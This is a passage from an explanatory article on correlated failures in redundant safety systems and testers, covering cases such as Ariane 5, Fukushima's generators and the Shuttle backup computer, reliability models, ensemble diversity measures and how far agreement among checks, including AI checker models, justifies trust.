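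The compiler evidence is limited because comparing outputs cannot reveal an error that every compiler makes in the same way. The group found that every compiler it tested sometimes mishandled "volatile", a keyword that restricts what the optimiser may do, but it did not check whether those errors coincided. Several C++ compilers also use the same commercial component to read source code, so a fault in it could affect them all.

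### Faults in the specification

Separate teams usually share at least one document, the specification. In the early experiments that Bishop reviews, it was the main cause of common faults. In one experiment, on reactor shutdown, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Ten faults were common to two of the three programs. A test based on an incomplete specification will probably leave out the same cases as the programs do.

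Another reactor experiment used teams in England, Norway and Finland. The teams had experienced programmers and good quality control, and no design faults were left when their programs were finally compared. All seven remaining faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five appeared in only one program each, because the teams had interpreted the requirements differently, but the other two each appeared in two programs.

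More formal notation reduces these faults by leaving fewer gaps and ambiguities. So does the UCLA process, which requires a coordinator to send every correction of the specification to all the teams and check that they act on it. In the first experiment with this process, only two common faults out of 93 came from the specification, one because some text was illegible and the other because a team had not responded to a change. Such a process works only if the specification is good to begin with. The NASA project had about 150 questions per team, while the later flight-control experiment with the revised UCLA process had 11.

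Teams can also write two specifications, but Bishop doubts the value of doing so routinely. The requirements may differ slightly, in which case correct programs will disagree.

### What each kind of difference removes

Using separate teams protects against mistakes that only one team would make, but not against a wrong specification or inputs that most programmers find hard. Shared training probably adds to the problem, but its effect is hard to isolate because people with the same training are usually also working on the same hard inputs. Other kinds of difference address some of the remaining shared failures.

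| Difference | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Slips and misreadings by one team | Errors in the specification, hard inputs, habits from shared training |
| Different programming languages | Mistakes that one language invites | Misunderstood requirements, wrong algorithms |
| Different compilers for the same source code | Faults that one compiler adds | Every fault in the source code |
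| Different algorithms | Errors that belong to one way of calculating | Cases that nobody thought of, errors in the specification |
| Separate specifications | Gaps and ambiguities in one document | Mistakes in the original request |
| Different sensors or physical principles | Failures of one sensor, errors in interpreting one signal | Hard steps in the processing that both channels need |

The last row is the strongest form of difference in the table, but Littlewood and colleagues warn that even this does not guarantee independent failures. The programmers of two channels that measure different things may still have found the same situations difficult.

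Keeping teams apart can also restrict useful communication. Boeing decided against diverse software for the flight controls of its 777 because separation would have limited communication between software engineers and system engineers, which it considered an important defence against errors in the requirements. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340, although the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Both companies used different types of processor in their redundant computers.

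## Why can a simpler, less capable backup be the safer choice?

A backup only has to work adequately after the main system has failed, so its designers can leave out most of what makes the main system complicated. A simple backup may fail more often than a second copy of the main system would, but it can still be the safer choice if it is less likely to fail at the same time and for the same reason as the main system.

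### The beta factor

Engineers who calculate the reliability of pumps and generators often use the beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed in 1975. It divides a unit's failures into those that affect that unit alone, such as a worn bearing, and common-cause failures, which disable every copy at once. The beta factor, *β*, is the common-cause share of the unit's failures. If each of two identical units fails with probability *p* when someone needs it, the chance that both fail is about:

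*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the second is the chance that both units happen to fail separately.

Suppose that each of two identical emergency generators fails once in 100 demands, and that 5% of those failures have a common cause that disables both. The chance of a common-cause failure is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005, and the chance of two separate failures is 0.0095², or about 0.00009. The generators therefore fail together about 5.9 times in 10,000 demands, while an engineer who ignored common causes would expect this only once.

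Suppose a cruder generator that fails three times in 100 replaces the second one. Its design, fuel supply and location differ from the first generator's, so the chance that one event disables both is only 0.00005. The chance that both fail is 0.00005 + 0.00995 × 0.02995, or about 3.5 in 10,000. The new generator is three times as likely to fail as the one it replaced, but double failures are about 40% less likely. It would remain the better choice as long as it failed fewer than about 5.4 times in 100.

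The table compares these pairs with groups of three. The last row assumes that any event that disables both the different generator and one of the originals also disables the other original.

| Generators | Demands on which all fail, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Two identical, with no common causes | 1.0 |
| Two identical | 5.9 |
| Three identical | 5.0 |
| One original and one different | 3.5 |
| Two identical and one different | 0.7 |

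A third copy helps very little because common causes alone disable all the copies five times in 10,000. Similarly, if better maintenance halved the separate failures of the identical pair but didn't reduce the common causes, double failures would fall only from 5.9 to 5.2 in 10,000.

The model's accuracy depends on its value for *β*, which is hard to estimate. Common-cause failures are so rare that a single plant seldom has enough of them to estimate it from, so engineers usually rely on general tables or records from many plants. *β* also combines different causes into a single number. Putting two generators in separate buildings helps protect them from a fire but does nothing about a mistake in their design.

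### An identical backup on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One supplied the main computer with data, and the other, which had identical hardware and software, ran alongside as a backup.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs the accident from radio data and from the memory of the two units, which searchers found in the debris. Both units were still running a pre-launch alignment routine that had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, which had happened once, in 1989.

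One step in the routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, according to an official summary that Kristiansen (1996) reproduced, and the number became too large. The backup shut down first. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

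The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, including this one, because they believed it could never become too large.

The shutdown followed the specification, which required a unit to stop its processor after any such error. This rule is sensible if errors come from random hardware faults, because the other unit will probably still be working. Here, as the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board points out, the rule switched off two healthy units, which the Board thought could have continued to supply their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists corrective measures that include switching off the alignment routine after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault.

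A simpler backup that stopped aligning itself at lift-off would not have had this fault. A separate team writing a full replacement might have repeated it, because the specification omitted Ariane 5's trajectory and required the shutdown.

### Thirteen generators at Fukushima

Physical differences can protect a backup from a common cause, but only if they extend to everything the backup needs. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Twelve of its 13 emergency diesel generators started, and the other was out of service for inspection. The tsunami arrived within an hour. The government Investigation Committee's *Overview of Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* gives the condition of each generator after the flood. The numbers in the table refer to the plant's six reactor units.

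| Generator | Cooling | Condition after the tsunami |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 2A, 3A, 3B | Seawater | Flooded in their basements |
| 4A | Seawater | Already out of service |
| 5A, 5B | Seawater | Dry, but the flood damaged equipment they needed |
| 6A and a third generator at Unit 6 | Seawater | Dry, but the flood disabled their cooling pumps |
| 2B, 4B | Air | Dry, but the flood disabled their switchgear |
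| 6B | Air | Still working |

The closest comparison is between 6A and 6B. Both generators and the switchgear that distributed their power stayed dry, but only 6A depended on seawater pumps, which stood outdoors near the shore. Operators later used power from 6B to run a pump at Unit 5 as well, and both reactors reached a safe, cold shutdown on 20 March.

Air cooling alone did not keep the other two air-cooled generators in service. Both were on the ground floor of a building where the water did not damage them, but they could not deliver power without their switchgear. Unit 6 was also on higher ground, where the water was at most about 1.5 metres deep. Around the main buildings of Units 1 to 4, it generally reached between 1.5 and 5.5 metres.

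### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

Four of the Space Shuttle's five flight computers ran the same software, and the fifth ran different backup software. The original design had no backup in case the shared software was wrong. Chevers writes in *The Backup Flight System* that a review panel considered this an unnecessary risk, partly because the method for keeping the four computers in step was complex and partly because the astronauts had no direct manual control.

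NASA therefore loaded the fifth computer with a separate, smaller program that could fly the Shuttle into orbit or back to the ground but did much less than the main software. The astronaut Mike Mullane recalls in Amazing Stories that Rockwell, not IBM, developed the backup software, and that the commander or pilot could switch to it by pressing a button on the control stick. All five computers were IBM machines, so the backup gave less protection against hardware flaws.

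The backup had to follow what the main computers were doing so that it could take over at any moment. This connection delayed the Shuttle's first flight. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) describes how astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup software on 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled launch, and could not. NASA's history of the launch adds that the backup could not communicate with two of the four main computers.

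The cause was a timing fault in the main software, which at startup could set some of its processes running one cycle too early relative to others. The backup tracked the main computers by the timing of their data requests and ignored requests that came at the wrong moment. The chance of a bad start was only about 1 in 67, which helps explain why testing had not exposed the fault. The launch was two days late, and Garman recalls in *STS-1 Failure to Sync* that engineers did not fully understand what had gone wrong until after the launch.

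The fault caused trouble only when the two programs ran together, so neither team could have found it by testing its own program alone. Having a different backup led to a two-day delay. No crew ever had to switch to the backup in flight, so the Shuttle's record contains no direct evidence of how much safety it added.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha made the general case for simple backups in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In Sha's model, a program's failure rate is proportional to its complexity and inversely proportional to the effort that goes into it. Because a project has a limited budget, writing several complex versions leaves less effort for each, so each is less reliable than a single version would have been.

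Suppose a complex program would fail once a year if it received the whole budget. If two such programs share the budget equally, each will fail twice a year. But if the second program is a tenth as complex, it will fail once every five years on half the budget. The complex program will still fail twice a year, which is tolerable if the simple one can take over each time.

In Sha's design, the complex controller handles desirable goals, such as a smooth ride or low fuel consumption, and the simple one handles essential goals, such as keeping the vehicle upright. A monitor lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still recover control. If the machine gets close to a state from which the simple controller could not recover, the monitor switches to the simple controller.

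The designers must prove that the simple controller and the monitor work and that the safe region is calculated correctly, but they don't have to prove that the complex controller is correct or even work out how it might fail. The design also limits performance, because the complex controller isn't allowed to put the machine in any state from which the simple one couldn't recover it.

Sha illustrates the idea with a program that sorts a list. Bubble sort is slow but short enough for a programmer to prove correct. The programmer can run a faster, unproven method first and then pass its output to bubble sort. If the list is already in order, bubble sort goes through it once and finishes. If the fast method left items out of order, bubble sort corrects the order but takes longer. The programmer must also prevent the fast method from running forever or changing the items themselves, since bubble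 sort would sort the altered items without detecting the change.

The rule for switching to a backup must be designed as carefully as the backup itself. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. The tanks feeding two of its four engines ran empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfers was calculating the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them.

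A simpler device on the A340 measured the fuel levels separately and could warn that they were low. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed, and the system still rated one of them healthy enough to be in charge. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added this rule to avoid false alarms, because the main computers had more sensor data and could measure fuel levels more accurately. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Investigators recommended that the simpler device always be able to trigger the warning.

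### A backup that may have no faults at all

Simplicity can also make a system's safety easier to establish. When both channels of a protection system contain faults, engineers can't multiply the channels' failure rates to find how often both will fail, because the same situations may be hard for both, as with separately written programs. Littlewood and Rushby showed how to avoid this problem when the backup is simple enough that it may have no faults.

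The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software. An engineer could reasonably argue that it probably has no design faults.

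The main channel is A and the backup is B. The probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand is *p*A, and the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand, is *p*B. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

Whether B is imperfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If *p*A and *p*B are known, A's failure on a particular demand therefore reveals nothing about whether B is imperfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied:

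chance that both fail ≤ *p*A × *p*B

If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simpler backup is imperfect, both fail on at most one demand in 100,000.

A perfect B handles every demand, however hard, and the calculation assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. That is the most correlation possible, so the usual problem of correlated failures doesn't arise.

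With a more capable backup that fails once in 1,000 demands, an assessor who doesn't know the covariance can guarantee only that both systems fail together on at most one demand in 1,000. The simple backup supports a guarantee 100 times as strong, even though the assessor allows a 1% chance that it is useless.

A backup is "perfect" here if a design fault never makes it fail at the one critical function the system exists to perform. It may depart from its detailed requirements in ways that don't matter for safety, and engineers calculate the risk of hardware breakdowns separately. The evidence for perfection can include mathematical proofs about the design as well as tests. If a final test exposes even one failure, engineers must reject the claim of perfection and replace the whole channel.

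Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *p*B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 believable, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience estimating it. Their bound also covers only failures to act. A simple backup that often shut down a reactor for no reason could cost more than it was worth.

### When both estimates may be wrong

The product of *p*A and *p*B is a firm upper limit only if assessors know both values. In practice they have to estimate them, and one misunderstanding can make both estimates too low. If A fails in testing, for example, assessors may doubt whether the developers understood the requirements, which is also a reason to trust B less.

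Suppose assessors think there is a 50% chance that the developers understood the requirements. If they did, *p*A is 0.0002 and *p*B is 0.002. If they didn't, the figures are 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, as in the example above, and multiplying them gives 1 in 100,000. But multiplying *p*A by *p*B in each case and then averaging the two products gives 1.64 in 100,000. The difference is again a covariance, this time between what the assessors believe about A and what they believe about B.

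Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule for dealing with this, which Littlewood and Rushby quote, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that *p*A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that *p*B is too, they can be 85% confident that both channels fail together on fewer than one demand in 100 million. This holds however closely the two doubts are linked. But it leaves a 15% chance that the true figure is higher, perhaps much higher, so it doesn't give an average failure rate. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" backup, one that may fail, but too rarely to matter in practice. This extension also has to allow for the link between the two estimates.

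Littlewood and Rushby's own method is to put all the shared doubts into a separate probability, *C*, that something common to both channels is wrong. They assume that if it is, the system will certainly fail. The chance of failure is then at most about:

*C* + *p*A × *p*B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, which is also the recommended limit for claims about common-cause failures in British civil nuclear systems. With the earlier figures for the two channels, the total is 2 in 100,000. Reducing both *p*A and *p*B to 1 in 10,000 would cut their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000. By then, checking the requirements and any equipment that the two channels share would do more for safety than improving either channel.

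## How is shared error measured, and what does agreement prove?

Most of the calculations so far depend on how often two testers fail together. Anyone with a list of known faults can measure this by running both testers on the list and counting the faults that both miss. Measuring it is harder when the list is short or unrepresentative, and harder still when there is no list and the only evidence is the testers' agreement.

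### Overlap on known faults

In the earlier example, testers A, B and C find 80, 75 and 50 of 100 faults. The table lists five measures of how much A's misses overlap with B's and with C's.

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Joint misses | 16 | 10 |
| Catch rate on A's misses | 20% | 50% |
| Joint misses divided by the number expected under independence | 3.2 | 1 |
| Phi correlation | 0.64 | 0 |
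| Jaccard overlap of misses | 55% | 17% |

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to results that are simply right or wrong:

phi = (found by both × missed by both − found by A only × found by B only) / √(A's finds × A's misses × B's finds × B's misses)

For A and B, the phi coefficient is (71 × 16 − 9 × 4) / √(80 × 20 × 75 × 25), or 0.64. The Jaccard overlap is the number of faults both testers miss divided by the number at least one misses, which is 16/29 for A and B.

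Both measures are easy to misread. Phi can reach 1 only if the two testers miss the same number of faults. If C missed all 20 faults that A misses, it would add nothing under the any-alarm rule, but phi would be only 0.5. The Jaccard overlap depends on the miss rates even when the testers are independent. It is then 33% if each misses half of the faults and 5% if each misses a tenth. The catch rate on A's misses is more useful than either measure for choosing a second tester.

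### The effective number of votes

A correlation is more informative when there are many testers. Suppose *n* testers each estimate the same quantity, their errors have a variance of *s*², and any two of them have an error correlation of *ρ*. The average of their estimates has an error variance of:

*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

The average of *k* independent estimates has a variance of *s*²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

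*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

As *n* grows, *k* approaches 1/*ρ* but never exceeds it.

| Testers | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

When the correlation between testers' errors is 0.3, the first ten testers provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and the next 90 raise that number by only about 0.5. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that when sources' errors follow a joint normal distribution, a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

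The formula is exact for averages of equally good estimates, but it is only a rough guide for majority votes because their results also depend on how the errors cluster.

### How many known faults are enough

C caught 10 of the 20 faults that A missed, and B caught 4. If those 20 are a random sample of the faults that A misses, the 95% confidence intervals for the true catch rates on such faults are about 30% to 70% for C and about 8% to 42% for B. The intervals overlap, so even a test with 100 known faults leaves some doubt about which is the better partner for A.

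The precision depends only on how many faults A missed. Narrowing C's interval to 10 points either side of 50% would take about 100 of A's misses, or about 500 known faults at A's miss rate of 20%. A better first tester leaves fewer misses to measure with, which makes it harder to find out whether a second one is worth having. If A missed only 2% of faults, the same precision would take about 5,000 known faults.

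A perfect score is also weak evidence when the sample is small. Even if C had caught all 20 of A's misses, it might still fail to catch one in seven such misses in the long run.

### Where the known faults come from

People often plant faults to have enough for a measurement. This can make the measured overlap between testers misleading, because a fault that someone thought of planting may be easier to find than one that nobody thought of.

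The earlier pair of testers, who each miss 10% of easy faults and 50% of hard ones, shows how large the effect can be. If all the planted faults are easy, 1% of them get past both testers, as independence predicts, and phi is 0. If half of the real faults are hard, 13% of the real faults get past both, and phi is 0.19. Testing with the planted faults would therefore underestimate the joint misses by a factor of 13.

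Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a similar warning about AI models that check other models' answers. A checker may be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the errors that the model it checks tends to make. Han therefore recommends measuring a checker on that model's own errors rather than on synthetic ones.

Using old faults from a project's records avoids artificial examples, but the records contain only faults that somebody found. If the testers under study resemble the ones who found those faults, the records will lack the faults that both groups miss, and joint misses will look rarer than they are. Faults first revealed by accidents or customers' complaints are better for this purpose because no tester had to find them.

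### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Often nobody knows how many faults there are. Ecologists face the same problem when they count the fish in a lake, so they catch some, mark and release them, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two testers in place of two catches.

Suppose A finds 80 faults and C finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. C has found half of A's finds. If it is equally good at finding the faults that A missed, its 50 finds are half of the total, so there are 100 faults:

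estimated total = A's finds × C's finds / finds in common = 80 × 50 / 40 = 100

The two testers have found 90 different faults between them, so about 10 remain. Chance alone gives this estimate a typical error of about 5 faults, so the true number remaining could easily be between 0 and 20.

The calculation assumes that the testers' errors are independent. A and B find 80 and 75 faults, 71 of them in common, which gives an estimated total of 84.5. They have found 84 between them, so a manager would conclude that the program was almost free of faults, but 16 remain. Positive correlation always lowers the estimate, because the many shared finds look like evidence that few faults are left, and negative correlation raises it.

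The counts from two testers aren't enough to detect this correlation, because that would require knowing how many faults both missed, which is what the method is supposed to estimate. A third tester provides more counts to compare, and with some further assumptions a statistician can use them to estimate the correlation between pairs. But a blind spot that all three share still can't be detected from the counts. False alarms cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If C also reported 10 false alarms that A did not, and nobody removed them, the estimate for A and C would rise from 100 to 120.

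### Why a diversity score is not enough

Researchers who combine AI classifiers have long wanted a single number that measures how different a group's members are, so that they could choose a good group without testing every combination. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compared ten such measures, including phi and the rate of joint misses.

A measure based on how evenly the votes split can fail completely. If two testers are always right and a third is always wrong, a majority vote is always right. Replacing one of the good testers with another that is always wrong makes the majority always wrong. Both groups still get the highest possible score, because the measure doesn't depend on which side is right.

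Groups can also perform very differently when all their members are equally accurate. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed every way in which three classifiers could each get 18 of 30 items right. In one of these groups, a majority vote gets only 17 items right, fewer than any member does alone, even though the errors are slightly negatively correlated on average, which should help. On 13 items only one classifier is right, and the other two outvote it. On 7 items all three are right, one more than a majority needs. At least one classifier is right on every item, so the same group would get a perfect score on a task where one correct answer is enough.

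In a more realistic experiment, Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 groups of three classifiers to identify breast cancer from measurements of cells. They compared each group's diversity with how much more accurate its majority vote was than its best member. The strongest correlation for any measure of diversity was 0.38, too weak to be useful for choosing a group. The gains were small, which made them hard to predict. Other ways of building groups might produce a stronger correlation.

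Shipp and Kuncheva had earlier tried ten measures on two sets of data. Only the rate of joint misses and a measure of how unevenly difficulty is spread correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of the combined verdict. This did not surprise them, since both measures are indirectly linked to that accuracy. Someone with the data to calculate these measures can usually calculate the accuracy directly.

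Diversity also has a cost. For a plain average of estimates, a result that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 states the trade exactly:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

The second term on the right is the diversity. In the earlier example, one surveyor values a house £10,000 too high and another £6,000 too low. With errors measured in thousands of pounds, the average squared error is 68 and the diversity is 64. Subtracting the diversity leaves 4, the square of the £2,000 error in the average of the two valuations. If the second surveyor's valuation were £20,000 too low instead, the diversity would rise to 225, but the average squared error would rise more, to 250, and the average valuation would be £5,000 too low.

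In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) extend this to many other ways of scoring predictions. In their general form, a group's expected loss is its members' average bias plus their average variance, minus their diversity. They conclude that designers should balance diversity against the other two terms rather than maximise it. No such formula holds for right-or-wrong verdicts, where the effect of diversity depends on what the correct answers are. A dissenting vote does no harm when the majority is right, but when the majority is wrong, the dissenting vote is correct and doesn't change the group's verdict.

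Pairwise measures also don't show how often three testers all miss the same fault. Suppose three testers each miss half of the faults, and every pair jointly misses a quarter, as independence predicts. All three might miss the same quarter, or there might be no fault that all three miss. Han cites a proof by Josef Chen that, in general, the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. A designer who plans to use three testers therefore has to measure all three together, using the rule that will combine their results.

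### What five passes are worth

When there are no known faults to count, people often trust an answer because several checks agree on it. Han works out how much trust this agreement justifies when the checks share errors. In Han's model, a system returns an answer only if every check passes it, which is the any-alarm rule applied to answers.

Suppose half of the answers are right, the checks always pass right answers, and each check passes 30% of wrong ones on average. If the checks were independent, a wrong answer would pass all five of them 0.3⁵ of the time, or about once in 400, and an answer that passed all five would have a 99.8% chance of being right.

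But some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Write *a* for the difficulty of a wrong answer, here the chance that a check passes it. The share of wrong answers that pass *k* checks is the mean of *a*ᵏ, so with even odds at the start:

chance that an answer which passes *k* checks is right = 1 / (1 + mean of *a*ᵏ)

Han measures the correlation between checks as the variance of *a* divided by *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the mean of *a*. The table shows the results for a correlation of 0.3 when *a* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

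| Checks passed | Share of remaining errors that the last check passes | Chance that the answer is right | The same, if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

As with faults, the errors that get through are mostly the hard ones, so the second check removes only 49% of those left and the fifth only 26%. After five checks the chance of error is 4.7%, about 20 times what it would be if the checks were independent. After ten checks it is about 3,000 times the figure for independent checks.

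### The ceiling set by a blind spot

With a beta distribution, enough checks will eventually remove almost every error. A blind spot prevents that. Suppose that a share *w* of the wrong answers passes every check, however many there are. If *p* is the share of answers that are right to begin with, then after endless checking all the right answers remain, along with a share *w* of the wrong ones. The chance that an answer is right therefore can't rise above:

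*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

If the odds start even and a check always misses the same 10% of errors, repeating it can raise confidence to at most 91%. A single check of a different kind could do more than any number of repeats. If it caught 70% of the errors the first check misses, the limit would rise to 97%.

Two verdicts on each of many known errors are enough to estimate the correlation. In Han's simulation with 4,000 errors, this gave 0.27 when the true value was 0.30. Measuring the ceiling takes more work, because the same correlation can go with very different ceilings. Suppose the checks always pass 11.4% of errors and pass each of the others 21% of the time. The average pass rate is again 30% and the correlation again 0.3, so the first two rows of the table would be the same. But the chance that an answer is right would never rise above 89.8%, however many checks it passed, while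 in the table it reaches 98.2% after ten checks.

It takes many runs on the same errors to distinguish a checker that always misses some of them from one that almost always does. Han simulated one checker that always missed a tenth of errors and another that missed the same tenth 97% of the time. With five verdicts per error, the two were almost indistinguishable, and it took about 50 to tell them apart.

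Real checks also reject some right answers, so more checking can make the surviving answers less trustworthy. In another of Han's examples, checks pass 67% of right answers on average and 30% of wrong ones. An answer that passes five checks has a 78.7% chance of being right, but one that passes 20 has only a 62.3% chance. Few right answers are conventional enough to pass every check, and by the 20th check they are being rejected faster than the most convincing errors. Han has tested the theory only on simulated data, so how well these curves fit real checkers is still unknown.

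### When everyone agrees

Unanimous agreement can be a reason for suspicion. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) mentions many witnesses who all pick the same suspect from a police line-up. Memory is unreliable, so if the witnesses were independent, at least one would probably mistakenly pick someone else. If they all agree, something may have influenced them all.

Suppose the suspect is 50% likely to be guilty before anyone looks at the line-up. There is a 1% chance that something, such as a hint from a police officer, makes every witness pick the suspect. Otherwise, each witness independently picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time. If three witnesses all pick the suspect, the chance of guilt is 98%. With ten it is 92%, and with twenty it is only 68%, because a tainted line-up is now more likely than twenty witnesses independently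 picking a guilty suspect. If only nineteen of the twenty had picked the suspect, guilt would be almost certain, since the one dissent would show that nothing had made every witness pick the suspect.

Similarly, if ten reviewers who each usually miss some faults all pass a difficult piece of work without comment, they may have relied on the same summary or copied the first reviewer's verdict.

### The variety-of-evidence thesis

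In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, showed that the thesis can fail because, under certain conditions, two positive results from one instrument support a hypothesis more than two from different instruments do.

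In their model, an instrument is either reliable or not. A reliable one always gives the right answer, and an unreliable one gives answers at random, saying yes with probability *a* whatever the truth is. Write *r* for the chance that an instrument is reliable. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, gives a simplified version in which repeating one instrument is the better choice if:

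(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) > 0.5

Suppose *a* and *r* are both 0.2, and the hypothesis starts with a 50% chance of being true. One positive result raises this to 69%. A second raises it to 84% if it comes from a different instrument, and to 88% if it comes from the same one. The same instrument adds more because an instrument that gives random results would rarely give two positives. Two positives from the same instrument therefore raise the chance that it is reliable from 20% to 76%, compared with only 46% for each of two different instruments.

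By this formula, if an instrument is at least 50% likely to be reliable, using it twice is never better than using two different instruments. Claveau's main objection is that unreliable sources in science seldom answer at random. An economist who runs the same calculation twice on the same data will get the same result twice, whether or not the data are suitable. Claveau therefore changes the model so that an unreliable source is biased and always gives the same answer. A second result from the same instrument then adds nothing, so the probability of the hypothesis in the example stays at 69%, and two different instruments are always better than one.

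Claveau's other example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected a systematic error, so an identical repeat with the same outcome would have convinced hardly anyone. A more useful test came from ICARUS, a different detector that timed neutrinos from the same beam and did not find them travelling faster than light. OPERA's result turned out to be caused by a defect in its equipment.

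The two models describe different kinds of unreliability. Repeating a test can expose an instrument that gives erratic results, but only a different method can expose a steady bias. Real instruments are usually both somewhat erratic and somewhat biased. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes model reliable instruments that sometimes make mistakes and biased ones that don't always give the same answer. The thesis still fails in some cases in their model, but in considerably fewer than in Hartmann and Bovens's.

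Claveau found that making two sources slightly more independent could weaken the support they gave, but only when each source had less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traced these exceptions to how Claveau had measured partial independence. They disappear with a simpler measure that avoids two inconsistencies in Claveau's, but the exceptions that Hartmann and Bovens found remain.

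### Ruling out other explanations

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that independence is the wrong test of variety in evidence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He wondered whether some living force in the pollen caused the motion, so he tried powdered minerals, and they moved too. The experiments were almost the same apart from the particles, so a flaw such as a problem with how the particles were suspended would probably have affected both. They were far from independent, but the second was still valuable because it ruled out a living force as the explanation.

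On Schupbach's account, a new method adds useful variety if it can distinguish the hypothesis from a rival explanation that earlier results left open. For a second tester, this means asking what else could explain the first tester's verdict, and whether the second would give a different verdict if that explanation were true. A second tester can meet this standard even if it shares most of the first one's weaknesses, as long as it lacks the weakness that could explain the first one's verdict.

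Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that the account fits experiments like Brown's but argues that it often fails for computer models. If several models of an epidemic all predict that a measure will work, the fact that it would work explains their agreement only if the models are good enough to detect this. Harris argues that the account can't apply when the models make incompatible assumptions about the real system, as models of epidemics, economies and the climate often do.

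The measurement of the electron's charge shows how long a shared error can last when every repeat depends on the same figure. Robert Millikan measured the charge by watching tiny charged drops of oil move through air between two metal plates. By 1917 he had a value with a stated uncertainty of about 0.1%, but it was about 0.6% too low. His calculation used a figure for the viscosity of air that was slightly too small. The calculated charge varies as the viscosity to the power of 3/2, so an error of 0.4% in the viscosity is enough to produce one of 0.6% in the charge. Measuring more drops reduced the scatter but left this error unchanged.

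Around 1930, physicists obtained a higher value for the electron's charge by a method that did not involve air. They used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal, and from that calculated the number of atoms in a standard quantity of a substance. Electrolysis had already given the total charge of that number of electrons, so they could divide to get the charge of one. The disagreement did not show which method was wrong, and some physicists suspected the X-ray measurements. New measurements in the 1930s showed that the accepted figure for the viscosity of air was wrong, and correcting it brought the oil-drop value close to the X-ray one.

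## Do AI models catch each other's mistakes?

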